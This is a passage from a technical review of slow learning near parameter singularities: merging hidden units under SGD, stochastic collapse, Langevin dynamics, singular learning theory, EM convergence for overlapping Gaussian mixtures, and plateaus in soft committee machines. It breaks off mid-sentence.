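Sato and colleagues had already seen this merging in simulations in 2020. They trained the two-tanh student on Fukumizu and Amari's target, one example at a time, with a learning rate of 0.1. The targets had no noise, so the only randomness was in the inputs, which they drew from normal distributions with different variances.

With variance 1, Sato and colleagues started 100,000 students from random weights between −1 and 1 and gave them all the same sequence of inputs. Many students had nearly equal input weights after 10,000 updates and nearly equal output weights after 30,000. About 20% of the students stayed near this fully merged state for an extremely long time. Sato and colleagues compared the effect to synchronisation, in which separate oscillators driven by the same random signal fall into step. Two hidden units likewise receive the same example and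 the same error at every update.

Their explanation expands the update one order further in the separation. With one input, and with $e$ now the error that a merged unit would leave,

$$\Delta(v_2 - v_1) \approx \eta\, e\,\varphi'(ax)\,ux - \tfrac{\eta}{2}(v_2 - v_1)\,\varphi'(ax)^2u^2x^2.$$

The last term always shrinks the difference. Under exact gradient descent $u$ goes to zero and the shrinking stops, but under SGD $u$ keeps fluctuating and the shrinking continues. The theorem assumes a bounded target, bounded weights, input weights away from zero and a small learning rate. Its proof is weak where it treats the first term as negligible without showing that the term averages out. The first term is proportional to $u$ and the last to $u^2$, so the first is larger when the units are close. The penalty on gradient size is a separate reason to believe the conclusion.

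Sato and colleagues also measured how long students took to leave the region around the merged state. Escape was fastest when the inputs had a variance of about 0.07, and slow at both 0.004 and 0.15. They concluded that the classical picture, in which stronger noise means faster escape, is insufficient here. But changing the input variance changes the average loss as well as the noise. At a variance of 0.004, a typical input has a magnitude of about 0.06, which makes the gradients tiny, so training would be slow with or without noise. Varying the batch size at a fixed input distribution would have isolated the effect of the noise.

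### Stochastic collapse

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, gave a general condition for noise to hold a trajectory. They studied sets of parameters that SGD cannot leave, whatever examples it draws. For a pair of units, the set is where the two have the same input weights and the same output weights, so $u = 0$ and $z = 0$. The midpoint is the only point of the critical line in this set. For a single tanh unit, the set is where all its weights are zero.

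The noise that could carry a trajectory away from such a set fades as the trajectory approaches it. Let $\theta$ be the distance from the set in one dimension. Chen and colleagues approximate SGD near the set by

$$d\theta = -L''(0)\,\theta\,dt + \sqrt{D''(0)}\;\theta\,dB,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and $D$ measures the strength of the gradient noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The noise multiplies $\theta$ by random factors, and random factors that average 1 still tend to shrink what they multiply. A quantity that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at three quarters of its starting value. In this equation the logarithm of $\theta$ drifts at the rate $-\left(L''(0) + \tfrac12D''(0)\right)$, so the set attracts when

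$$L''(0) + \tfrac12 D''(0) > 0.$$

The curvature $L''(0)$ can be negative, so strong enough noise can hold a trajectory at a saddle or even at a local maximum of the training loss, which gradient descent on the full dataset would leave. In one of their examples, the loss $\tfrac14(\theta^2 - \mu)^2$ has minima at $\pm\sqrt\mu$ and a maximum at zero, and the noise has strength $\zeta\theta$. When $\zeta^2$ exceeds $2\mu$, the trajectories end at the maximum.

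They applied the condition to the one-unit network at the origin, where both of its weights are zero. Suppose training adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $\zeta$ to the targets. The origin then attracts if

$$\frac{\varphi'(0)\,\eta\,\zeta^2}{2} > \frac{\left|\sum_i x_iy_i\right|}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the size of the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. For a tanh unit with a learning rate of 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, a slope below 0.05 is too weak to keep the unit alive.

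For pairs of identical units, Chen and colleagues gave a two-unit toy example and relied mainly on experiments. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18, two standard image classifiers, on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, replacing the ReLU with a smooth activation function. Several layers ended up with large clusters of units that had nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates typically left fewer distinct units, as the theory predicts. Changing the batch size had irregular effects, although in the theory only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters. The theory also replaces SGD's discrete updates with a continuous equation that matches only the mean and variance of each step.

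Chen and colleagues regarded the collapse as useful because it keeps a network from fitting noise, but it also delays learning. In their analysis of a two-layer linear network, the student learns each pattern in the data separately. When the student's strength on a pattern is near zero, its logarithm drifts at the rate $2\tilde s - \eta\zeta^2$, where $\tilde s$ is the strength of the pattern in the data. A high learning rate $\eta$ makes this drift negative, and a later cut in the learning rate makes it positive again. The student's strength then has to grow back from the value the collapse left it at.

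Suppose $\eta\zeta^2$ is $3\tilde s$ at first and $0.3\tilde s$ after the learning rate is cut tenfold. The logarithm falls at the rate $\tilde s$ before the cut and rises at $1.7\tilde s$ after it, but each update then covers a tenth as much time, so recovery takes nearly six updates for every one spent collapsing. In the image classifiers, cutting the learning rate later left fewer distinct units and gave better final test accuracy, even though the training loss and test accuracy had stopped improving well before the cut. This agrees with the mechanism, although these runs did not measure how long any single unit took to recover.

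### Langevin noise

These results all depend on noise that fades near a singular set. Langevin dynamics adds noise of the same strength in every direction and at every point, and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics approximates this by adding Gaussian noise to each SGD update. This noise pushes the parameters along flat directions, which single-example gradients cannot do. It also continues after a perfect fit, where ordinary SGD on a squared loss stops because every gradient contains the error $e$ as a factor.

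Fukumizu and Amari's argument holds for Langevin noise, which moves $z$ directly and, on average, pushes it towards an exit. The curvature of the loss beside the attracting segment is proportional to $1 - z^2$, so the valley widens towards the ends, and a randomly jittering trajectory tends to drift into the wider part. With one input, the average push on $z$ is proportional to $z/(1 - z^2)$. Under SGD, the average push is instead towards the middle of the segment.

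Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied a similar drift wherever a loss $V$ is exactly zero. The process is

$$dX = -\beta\nabla V(X)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dB,$$

and it starts on the zero set. A large $\beta$ corresponds to a small learning rate, and as $\beta$ grows the process can no longer leave the set. Larsson's example is $V = x_1^{2k_1}x_2^{2k_2}$, which is zero on both coordinate axes. On the $x_1$-axis, $x_2$ fluctuates quickly around zero, and $\beta V$ averages $1/(2k_2)$ at every position along the axis. Since $\partial V/\partial x_1 = 2k_1V/x_1$, the slow motion along the axis is approximately

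$$dx_1 = -\frac{k_1}{k_2}\,\frac{1}{x_1}\,dt + \sqrt2\,dB_1.$$

The pull towards the crossing grows without limit as the process approaches it. If $k_1 = k_2$, the process reaches the origin and stays there. This happens in the one-unit network with a target of zero, because its loss near the origin is proportional to $v^2a^2$. If $V = x_1^4x_2^2$, a process that starts on the $x_1$-axis moves to the $x_2$-axis when it reaches the crossing and never returns. The low-loss region is wider around the $x_2$-axis, because the loss there rises only as the fourth power of the distance from the axis.

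For a general loss, Larsson uses the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ to measure how much low-loss volume surrounds a point of the zero set. The volume of nearby parameters with loss below $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, sometimes with a logarithmic factor, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a more singular point. The candidate limit process moves within a region of constant $\lambda$ until it reaches a more singular region, then continues within that region.

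Larsson does not prove that Langevin dynamics converges to this limit, or that the motions in different regions join into one process. The derivation requires a real-analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. It describes the vanishing-learning-rate limit on a fixed dataset, after training has reached zero loss. The method also covers connected sets of local minima. It does not directly extend to noise like SGD's, whose strength depends on direction and position.

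### What the Bayesian posterior adds

If Langevin dynamics runs long enough, it visits parameter settings in proportion to $e^{-\beta V}$. A Bayesian posterior has the same form. It weights each setting by its prior probability and by how well it fits the data, so with $n$ examples most of the weight falls on settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the best. Singular points get more of this weight because more of the settings around them have a loss that low.

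For two parameters between −1 and 1, the regular loss $x^2 + y^2$ is below 0.0001 over an area of about 0.0003. The singular loss $x^2y^2$ is below 0.0001 over an area of about 0.22, about 700 times as large. Watanabe's singular learning theory shows that the posterior concentrates on the most singular solutions as data accumulate, if the model can represent the true distribution and the loss is analytic.

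This statement is about volume, not the path SGD takes. SGD starts at one point and follows local gradients, so it may never come near the region with the most volume, or may not have time to settle there. In the LessWrong discussion *my impression of singular learning theory*, a sceptic accepted that volume clusters at singular points but saw no mechanism that would attract SGD to them. Stochastic collapse is such a mechanism for some sets, but it works through fading noise rather than volume, and the two can favour different points. On the attracting segment of the critical line, volume favours the ends, while SGD's noise favours the middle.

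*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) tried to connect the two by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material. An ordinary random walk covers a distance that grows as $t^{1/2}$. In this model the distance grows as $t^{d_s/(2\lambda)}$, where the spectral dimension $d_s$ describes how fast the volume of visited parameter settings grows. The paper argues that $d_s$ cannot exceed $\lambda$, so the exponent is at most one half and the walk is usually slower than an ordinary one.

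SGD crosses a singular region slowly because the region contains a large volume of nearly equivalent parameter settings to wander through. The crossing time is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated loss. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 makes the crossing ten times longer, other things being equal. This estimate assumes a zero gradient and equal noise in all flat directions, as in the Langevin picture. The wider theory assumes large batches, a small learning rate, parameters near a critical point and an approximate steady state. It also replaces the direction-dependent noise of SGD with a single number.

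Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the model by continuing to train already trained networks and recording how far the weights moved. A power law fitted the movement closely, with exponents between 0.32 and 0.49 for three small language models and at most 0.004 for three image classifiers. An exponent of 0.004 means that a thousand times more training moves the weights only about 3% farther. But they calculated $d_s$ from the same movement curves, using the measured $\lambda$, so the fit supports the power law but not its link to $\lambda$. A strong correlation between average $\lambda$ and total movement, across many networks trained on MNIST, is better evidence for that link. Weights that barely move after training has converged are not evidence of a plateau in the middle of training.

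To compare SGD with the posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents and grouped the solutions into clusters. They used Langevin sampling to approximate the true posterior. SGD put more weight on one cluster than the posterior did, and its solutions tended to have low $\lambda$. After they corrected for how easily SGD can reach each region, the two distributions agreed almost exactly. They chose the correction's length scale by comparing the theory with SGD's distribution, so part of the agreement comes from fitting.

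## Why is fitting a mixture slow when its components overlap?

When two components of a Gaussian mixture coincide, the parameters lie on a critical line, as they do when two hidden units are identical. If the data come from two components, this line repels trajectories instead of trapping them. Fitting is still slow because data from two overlapping components look almost exactly like data from one.

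The model is again $p(x) = \pi\,\psi(x-\mu_1) + (1-\pi)\,\psi(x-\mu_2)$, in which each component has variance 1. It is singular where the two means are equal or one component has all the weight.

### Two components that look like one

Fitting a mixture means choosing the parameters that give the data the highest average log-probability. The loss $L$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the true density's average log-probability minus the model's.

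The overall mean, $\pi\mu_1 + (1-\pi)\mu_2$, is easy to fit. The loss from a wrong mean is about half the squared error however close the components are, so gradient flow on the mean removes the error at a rate of about 1 per unit of time. After that, only the higher moments carry information about the separation $u = \mu_2 - \mu_1$. With the mean at zero, the mixture has variance $1 + V$, where

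$$V = \pi(1-\pi)u^2,$$

and a third moment of size $\pi(1-\pi)|1-2\pi||u|^3$. Halving the separation divides $V$ by 4 and the third moment by 8. When $u$ is small, nearly all the information is therefore in the variance, and the variance depends only on the product $\pi(1-\pi)u^2$. Equal weights with a separation of 0.69 give the same variance as weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with a separation of 0.75.

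Expanding the log-density for small $u$ gives

$$\log p(x) \approx \log\psi(x) + \tfrac12 V(x^2-1) - \tfrac18V^2(x^2-1)^2.$$

If the data have variance $1 + V^*$, then $x^2 - 1$ averages $V^*$ and its square averages about 2. The loss is therefore

$$L \approx \tfrac14(V - V^*)^2.$$

Write $c_2(\pi) = \pi(1-\pi)$. Gradient flow on this loss is

$$\dot u = c_2(\pi)\,u\,(V^* - V), \qquad \dot\pi = \tfrac12(1-2\pi)\,u^2\,(V^* - V),$$

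which Amari and colleagues derived in their 2006 survey. They took $u$ and $\pi$ as the coordinates. Gradient descent on the two means directly moves $u$ up to twice as fast but otherwise behaves in the same way.

### Leaving the overlap and approaching it

Suppose the true components are $u^*$ apart and the true mixing weight is $\pi^*$. When the fitted components nearly coincide, $V$ is negligible and

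$$\dot u = c_2(\pi)\,c_2(\pi^*)\,u^{*2}\,u.$$

With $\pi^* = 0.7$, $u^* = 0.75$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the growth rate is 0.25 × 0.21 × 0.5625, or about 0.03, so the separation takes about 78 units of time to grow tenfold. If $u^*$ is 0.25 instead, growth is nine times slower and a tenfold increase takes about 700 units.

The plateau is also only slightly above the minimum. The difference in loss is $\tfrac14V^{*2}$, which is about 0.0035 per data point for $u^* = 0.75$ and 0.00004 for $u^* = 0.25$. The better model therefore needs about 290 data points to gain one unit of log-likelihood in the first case and about 23,000 in the second. This small difference makes a strongly overlapping mixture both slow to fit and hard to detect.

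The growth rate is positive for every $\pi$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the critical line has no attracting segment. For hidden units, the segment with $|z| < 1$ attracts only if $H$ is negative. Here $H = V^*/4$, which is positive because data from a true mixture always have excess variance. The survey's comparison of the singular set to a black hole therefore does not fit overlapping components in this mixture. Components that start too far apart move together only until $V$ falls to $V^*$. For $u^* = 0.75$ and $\pi^* = 0.7$, they stay at least 0.69 apart.

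If the data come from a single component, $V^* = 0$ and the flow becomes

$$\dot u = -c_2(\pi)^2u^3.$$

Here the components should overlap, and gradient descent pulls them together, but the pull is proportional to the cube of their separation $u$. As a result, $1/u^2$ grows at the constant rate $2c_2(\pi)^2$, so $u$ falls as $t^{-1/2}$ and the loss as $t^{-2}$. Redundant hidden units converge at the same power-law rates. The mixing weight $\pi$ moves away from one half slowly, at a rate of order $u^4$. Starting from $\pi = 0.3$ and $u = 0.3$, it ends near 0.25.

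Dividing $\dot\pi$ by $\dot u$ removes $V^* - V$, so the trajectories follow the same curves in both cases:

$$u^2 = \tfrac14(1-2\pi)^2 - \tfrac12\log|1-2\pi| + C.$$

They run outwards when the true components are separated and inwards when there is only one.

### The curve of equal variance

Both velocities contain the factor $V^* - V$, so to this order the flow stops anywhere on the curve $\pi(1-\pi)u^2 = V^*$. Only one point on the curve gives the true parameters, up to swapping the two components. Moving along the curve to that point depends on the third moment, which provides a much weaker signal.

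Amari and colleagues simulated this with $u^* = 0.75$ and $\pi^* = 0.7$, estimating the gradient at every step from a million new samples. Trajectories from several starting points first converged on the curve and then moved slowly along it to the optimum. Starting from $u = 0.9$ and $\pi = 0.6$, the loss fell slowly with ordinary gradient descent but faster with the natural gradient, which rescales each step by the inverse Fisher matrix.

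To estimate how slow the last stretch is, we add one twelfth of the squared error in the third moment to the loss. At the true parameters in this example, the Hessian in $u$ and $\pi$ then has eigenvalues of about 0.075 and 0.005, so errors across the curve shrink 15 times as fast as errors along it. For $u^* = 0.25$, the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.00001, roughly 500 times lower, because the third moment scales as $u^3$ and the eigenvalue depends on its square. Strong overlap therefore slows the approach along the curve far more than the escape from the critical line.

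### EM near the singularity

Most people fit mixtures with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which has no learning rate. In each iteration, the E-step uses the current parameters to compute the probability $r_i(x)$ that data point $x$ came from component $i$. The M-step then sets each mixing weight to the average of $r_i$ over the data, and each mean to the average of the data points weighted by $r_i$.

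The M-step changes a mean by

$$\mu_i^{\text{new}} - \mu_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r_i(x)(x-\mu_i)]}{\mathbb{E}[r_i(x)]}.$$

The numerator is the gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to $\mu_i$, so EM takes a gradient step of size $1/\mathbb{E}[r_i]$, which is about one over the component's weight when the components overlap. The step in the mixing weight is its gradient multiplied by $\pi(1-\pi)$. Xu and Jordan (1996) showed in *On Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures* that, in general, the EM step is the gradient multiplied by a matrix $P$. Near the overlap, the multipliers stay bounded while the gradient in $u$ goes to zero, so EM slows down too.

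For nearly identical components with the overall mean at zero, $r_i(x)$ is approximately component $i$'s weight times $1 + \mu_ix$. The M-step then gives

$$\mu_i^{\text{new}} \approx \mu_i\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] = (1 + V^*)\,\mu_i.$$

To first order, each iteration multiplies the separation by the variance of the data. With $\pi^* = 0.7$ and $u^* = 0.75$, the factor is 1.118, and the separation grows tenfold in about 21 iterations. With $u^* = 0.25$, the factor is 1.013, and tenfold growth takes about 177 iterations. If the data come from one component, the factor is exactly 1, and the higher-order terms determine how the separation changes.

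In *Singularity and Slow Convergence of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures* (2009), Hyeyoung Park and Tomoko Ozeki analysed EM near the singularity and found a slow manifold there, a curve or surface that trajectories reach quickly and then follow slowly. In their simulations, EM and gradient descent behaved the same way around it, as expected from the bounded multipliers.

### Balanced and unbalanced fits

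The most precise theorems on EM concern a simplified model with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$ and known weights $\pi$ and $1-\pi$, fitted to data from a single standard normal distribution, so the true value of $\theta$ is 0.

If the weights are equal, the E-step gives $r_1 - r_2 = \tanh(\theta x)$, and one iteration of EM is

$$\theta^{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}[x\tanh(\theta x)] \approx \theta\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] - \tfrac13\theta^3\,\mathbb{E}[x^4] = \theta - \theta^3.$$

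Wu and Zhou (2019), in *Randomly initialized EM algorithm for two-component Gaussian mixture achieves near optimality*, point out that EM here is gradient ascent with a step size of exactly 1, on a log-likelihood that falls by only about $\theta^4/4$ at a distance $\theta$ from its peak. Each iteration adds about 2 to $1/\theta^2$, so $\theta$ is about $1/\sqrt{2t}$ after $t$ iterations, which is 0.1 after 50 iterations and 0.01 after 5,000. Dwivedi, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *Singularity, Misspecification, and the Convergence Rate of EM*, proved upper and lower bounds of this form in any dimension. From any starting point, EM quickly comes within a constant distance of zero and then slows down.

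With unequal weights, the slope of $r_1 - r_2$ at $\theta = 0$ is $4\pi(1-\pi)x$, so

$$\theta^{\text{new}} \approx 4\pi(1-\pi)\,\theta = (1-\rho^2)\,\theta, \qquad \rho = |1-2\pi|.$$

Convergence is exponential. At $\pi = 0.3$, each iteration multiplies a small $\theta$ by about 0.84, so $\theta$ shrinks a hundredfold in about 26 iterations. Dwivedi and colleagues proved that, from any starting point, every iteration multiplies the size of $\theta$ by at most $1 - \rho^2/2$. A slight imbalance helps little. At $\pi = 0.49$, $\theta$ still takes about 2,000 iterations to reach 0.01.

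Unequal weights help because the model fixes the two component means at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The overall mean is then $(2\pi - 1)\theta$, so a nonzero $\theta$ shifts it, and the overall mean can be estimated well from the data. The Fisher information at $\theta = 0$ is $(2\pi-1)^2$. With equal weights, the overall mean is zero for every $\theta$, so the Fisher information at $\theta = 0$ is zero and $\theta$ can be identified only from the variance.

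Unequal weights lose their advantage when the two means are not tied together. Dwivedi and colleagues also ran EM with weights fixed at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and both means free to vary, and the estimates had the lower accuracy of the balanced case at all three weights. Free means can match the overall mean of the data however far apart they are.

If the means stay tied but EM also estimates the weight, the speed of convergence depends on the initial values. Dwivedi and colleagues proved that EM converges exponentially when the initial weight is far enough from one half and the initial $\theta$ is small. The condition is narrow, since for an initial weight of 0.1, $|\theta|$ must start below about 0.04. When they started the weight close to one half, EM converged slowly.

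Assylbekov, Legg and Pak (2025), in *Learning Overspecified Gaussian Mixtures Exponentially Fast with the EM Algorithm*, proved exponential convergence for more than two components if the means form a regular simplex (an equilateral triangle, for three components) and the weights satisfy a non-degeneracy condition. The same mechanism can work there, because the weighted average of a centred simplex's corners is zero only if all the weights are equal. *Overspecified Mixture Discriminant Analysis* (2025) extends the two-component analysis to learned variances.

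### What a finite sample changes

A real dataset of $n$ points never has a variance of exactly 1. If it is $1 + \varepsilon$, the balanced update becomes

$$\theta^{\text{new}} \approx (1+\varepsilon)\,\theta - \theta^3.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is positive, EM converges to $\theta = \sqrt\varepsilon$, a spurious separation that accounts for the excess variance. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, it converges to zero. Since $\varepsilon$ is typically about $\sqrt{2/n}$, the error in $\theta$ is of order $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 points, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.014 and the spurious $\theta$ is about 0.12. Near $\sqrt\varepsilon$, each iteration removes a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the remaining distance, so EM needs on the order of $\sqrt n$ iterations.

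Dwivedi and colleagues proved both rates, up to small corrections. In $d$ dimensions, balanced EM comes within about $(d/n)^{1/4}$ of the truth after about $(n/d)^{1/2}$ iterations. With unequal known weights and tied means, EM comes within about $(d/n)^{1/2}$ after about $\log(n/d)$ iterations. For 10,000 points in one dimension, these errors are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

Balanced EM cannot reach an error of 0.01 without around 100 million data points. With fewer, the estimate becomes as accurate as the data allow before the 5,000 iterations are finished, and the remaining iterations only fit the sample's excess variance more exactly.

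Wu and Zhou showed that the same limit applies when the data may come from two components with means $\pm\theta^*$ in $d$ dimensions. With infinite data, EM converges to a saddle point at zero if it starts exactly perpendicular to $\theta^*$. A random start is almost surely not perpendicular, but in high dimensions only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length lies along $\theta^*$, and this part has to grow. They proved that, for any bounded $\theta^*$, EM from a small random start comes within about $(d/n)^{1/4}$ of the truth in order $\sqrt n$ iterations with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. No method can do better than $(d/n)^{1/4}$ in the worst case.

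When $\theta^*$ is longer than this limit, the number of iterations is of order $\log n/|\theta^*|^2$. The denominator is $|\theta^*|^2$ because the data's excess variance along $\theta^*$ is $|\theta^*|^2$, so each iteration multiplies the estimate's small initial component in that direction by $1 + |\theta^*|^2$. When $\theta^*$ is shorter than the limit, no statistical test can reliably tell the mixture from a single Gaussian. EM is therefore slowest when the mixture is hardest to distinguish from a single Gaussian. The theorem covers only two equally weighted components with known variances.

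### Learning the variances as well

In practice the component variances are usually unknown, which removes the signal that the previous results rely on. In one dimension, a balanced mixture with means $\pm\theta$ and component variance $1 - \theta^2$ has an overall variance of 1 and matches the standard normal distribution in its first three moments. The fourth moment differs by $2\theta^4$, and the loss is about $\theta^8/12$.

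Dwivedi, Wainwright and colleagues proved in *Sharp Analysis of Expectation-Maximization for Weakly Identifiable Models* (2019) that when the variance is unknown, EM shrinks $\theta$ by only a fraction of order $\theta^6$ per iteration. With infinite data, reaching $\theta = 0.1$ takes hundreds of thousands of iterations, compared with 50 when the variance is known. The table gives the orders of magnitude for one-dimensional data from a single Gaussian and means tied at $\pm\theta$.

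| Fitted model | Moment that identifies $\theta$ | Fraction of $\theta$ removed per iteration | Iterations with $n$ points | Error in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal known weights, known variance | Mean | Constant | $\log n$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Equal weights, known variance | Variance | $\theta^2$ | $n^{1/2}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |
| Equal weights, learned variance | Fourth | $\theta^6$ | $n^{3/4}$ | $n^{-1/8}$ |

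In two or more dimensions, estimating a single variance shared by all directions gives the same rates as knowing the variance, because separating the means widens the distribution along only one direction, and changing a shared variance cannot reproduce that. In simulations where every component had its own unrestricted covariance, accuracy was again much worse. The 2019 paper also reports using EM to fit five components to data from three, estimating the weights, means and covariances. The error fell only as $n^{-0.12}$ in one dimension and $n^{-0.20}$ in two.

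### Why use extra components at all?

So far, a redundant component has only slowed fitting. With three or more true components, however, starting with too few fitted ones can make the fit fail. Jin and colleagues proved in 2016 that, for some well-separated mixtures of $m \geq 3$ equally weighted components, gradient-based EM with exactly $m$ fitted components almost always ends at a bad solution when $m$ is large. Such a solution typically places one fitted component between two true clusters.

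Fitting is slow in large part because of where the components start. If five components start at random data points drawn from five equally likely clusters, the chance that every cluster gets one is $5!/5^5$, or about 4%. With ten starting points it is about 52%, and with 15 about 83%.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*, proved a convergence theorem based on this observation. Gradient EM replaces the M-step with a single gradient step. If the true mixture has $m$ components with roughly equal weights, on the order of $m\log m$ fitted components are enough for gradient EM to recover it with high probability from a random start. At convergence, every fitted component either sits on a true mean or has zero weight. They ran 35 trials for each combination of true and fitted components, and the chance of recovery rose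 steeply around the predicted number of fitted components.

The proof divides training into two phases. At first the loss falls at least as fast as $1/t$, as the fitted components move towards their nearest true means. Below a threshold the bound changes. Zhou and colleagues show that the gradient is then at least of order $L^{3/4}$. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate of the squared gradient, so

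$$\dot L \lesssim -L^{3/2},$$

which gives $L$ of order $1/t^2$. This is the power law for two components fitted to one. Several fitted components around the same true mean can have errors that cancel in their weighted average, and only their spread remains to produce a gradient.

The theorem assumes that all components have the same known covariance and that the algorithm recomputes nearly optimal weights at every step. It also requires the true means to be at least a constant times $\sqrt{dn}$ apart, where $n$ is now the number of fitted components. With 20 components in five dimensions, $\sqrt{dn}$ is 10 standard deviations. The theorem therefore covers overlap among fitted copies of one true component, but not overlap among the true components.

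Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel (2026), in *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures*, describe the price of the extra components geometrically. For two equally weighted components fitted to one standard Gaussian, the Hessian in the two means at the solution is

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

When two fitted components share one true mean, moving both fitted means together raises the loss quadratically, but moving them apart around their weighted average raises it only as the fourth power of the distance. In larger mixtures, the loss is just as flat along every movement that leaves the weighted average of each group of components sharing a true mean unchanged. If 20 components share three true means in five dimensions, 85 of the 100 directions are flat, assuming all 20 keep some weight. With one fitted component per true mean, there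 are no such directions, and EM converges exponentially once it is close to the solution.

In a 2018 experiment, Dwivedi and colleagues showed that the slowdown can be limited to the redundant components. They fitted three components to data from two well-separated ones, starting two of the three near the same true mean. The estimate of the other true mean converged exponentially, while the redundant pair converged slowly.

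Extra components therefore reduce the risk of failure but make convergence slow at the end, and Wang and colleagues present a method that avoids most of this slowness. How much the slowness matters depends on the purpose of the fit. In the balanced example, $\theta$ is still 0.1 after 50 iterations, but the loss is only 0.000025. That is good enough for estimating the density, but someone who reads the fitted means as evidence of two groups would be misled.

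## What decides how long a plateau lasts in a two-layer network?

The equations for a merging pair of hidden units hold only near the singularity, but the length of a plateau also depends on how training gets there and on what eventually separates the units. *Online Learning in Soft Committee Machines* (Saad and Solla, 1995) gave a way to follow a two-layer network throughout training, as long as the network has many inputs and few hidden units. Most quantitative results on plateau length use this method.

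### Replacing the weights with overlaps

Saad and Solla train a student network with $K$ hidden units to match a teacher network with $M$. They fix every output weight at 1, so the student computes $\sum_i\varphi(a_i\cdot x)$, where $\varphi(s) = \mathrm{erf}(s/\sqrt2)$ is an S-shaped function similar to tanh. The teacher computes the same kind of sum with its own input weights $b_n$. Physicists call this kind of network a soft committee machine. The $d$ inputs are independent standard normals, and the student trains on each example only once.

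An input affects the two outputs only through the signals $s_i = a_i\cdot x$ and $r_n = b_n\cdot x$ that reach the hidden units. These signals are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps

$$Q_{ij} = a_i\cdot a_j, \qquad R_{in} = a_i\cdot b_n, \qquad T_{nm} = b_n\cdot b_m.$$

The average loss therefore depends only on the overlaps. The teacher's overlaps $T$ never change. With three student and three teacher units, $Q$ and $R$ contain 15 distinct numbers, however many inputs the network has.

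An example with error $e$ changes $a_i$ by $(\eta/d)\,\delta_i x$, where $\delta_i = e\,\varphi'(s_i)$. When $d$ is large, one example barely changes an overlap, and the random parts of many updates average out. The overlaps then obey

$$\frac{dR_{in}}{dt} = \mathbb{E}[\delta_i r_n], \qquad \frac{dQ_{ij}}{dt} = \mathbb{E}[\delta_i s_j + \delta_j s_i] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_i\delta_j].$$

Here $t$ is the gradient-flow time of the earlier sections, so reaching time $t$ with step size $\eta/d$ takes $td/\eta$ examples. The last term comes from the size of individual updates and is negligible for small $\eta$. All the averages have closed formulas for this $\varphi$, so one can solve the equations numerically instead of training a network.

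### The symmetric phase

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla apply the equations to a student and a teacher with three units each. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. The student soon enters a symmetric phase in which every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. For small $\eta$ and $K = M$, the equations have a fixed point there, at

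$$Q_{ij} = \frac{1}{2K-1}, \qquad R_{in} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}}.$$

$Q_{ij}$ is the same for $i = j$ and $i \neq j$, so the student's weight vectors are identical and the fixed point lies on the overlap singularity. The student has learned the direction of the teacher's average unit but none of the differences between the teacher's units. For three units, the loss at the fixed point is 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a network that always outputs zero.

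With all output weights fixed at 1, the units cannot leave by shifting output weight from one to another. They don't need to, because the fixed point is a saddle. Each student unit can become slightly more like one teacher unit and slightly less like the others. Saad and Solla call this specialisation, and they show that a small difference of this kind grows as $e^{t/\tau}$ with

$$\tau = \frac{\pi}{2K}(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}.$$

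The time constant $\tau$ is about 22 for $K = 3$ units and 66 for $K = 10$, and it approaches $2\pi K$ for large $K$. The growing difference between units leaves the loss unchanged to first order, so the loss curve looks flat while the units are already specialising.

A larger learning rate shortens the plateau in proportion, but above roughly $\eta = 5.4/K$ the student cannot converge to the teacher's weights. Since $\tau$ grows as $K$ and the largest usable $\eta$ shrinks as $1/K$, the number of examples needed for each $e$-fold of growth rises at least as fast as $K^2d$.

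### How symmetric the starting weights are

As at other ordinary saddles, the plateau lengthens only logarithmically as the starting asymmetry shrinks. Each tenfold reduction in the asymmetry adds about $2.3\tau$ to the plateau.

Saad and Solla drew the starting overlaps from the range 0 to $10^{-12}$. An overlap takes about 26 time constants to grow from $10^{-12}$ to the fixed-point value of 0.26. Random weights in a network with 1,000 inputs have overlaps of around 0.03, which take only two or three time constants to grow to 0.26. Their published curves therefore show a much longer plateau than a randomly initialised network of ordinary size would have.

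Yoshida and Okada solved similar equations for starting weights typical of $10^5$ and $10^7$ inputs. The larger network starts ten times closer to symmetry, but its plateau was only slightly longer. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, also found that the plateau's length depends only logarithmically on the variance of the starting overlaps. The starting point therefore affects the plateau's length much less than anything that changes $\tau$.

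### Teacher units that resemble each other

The similarity of the teacher's units changes $\tau$ strongly. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, studied two student and two teacher units, with an angle $\kappa$ between the teacher's weight vectors. Near the saddle, the angle $\lambda$ between the student's two vectors grows at the rate

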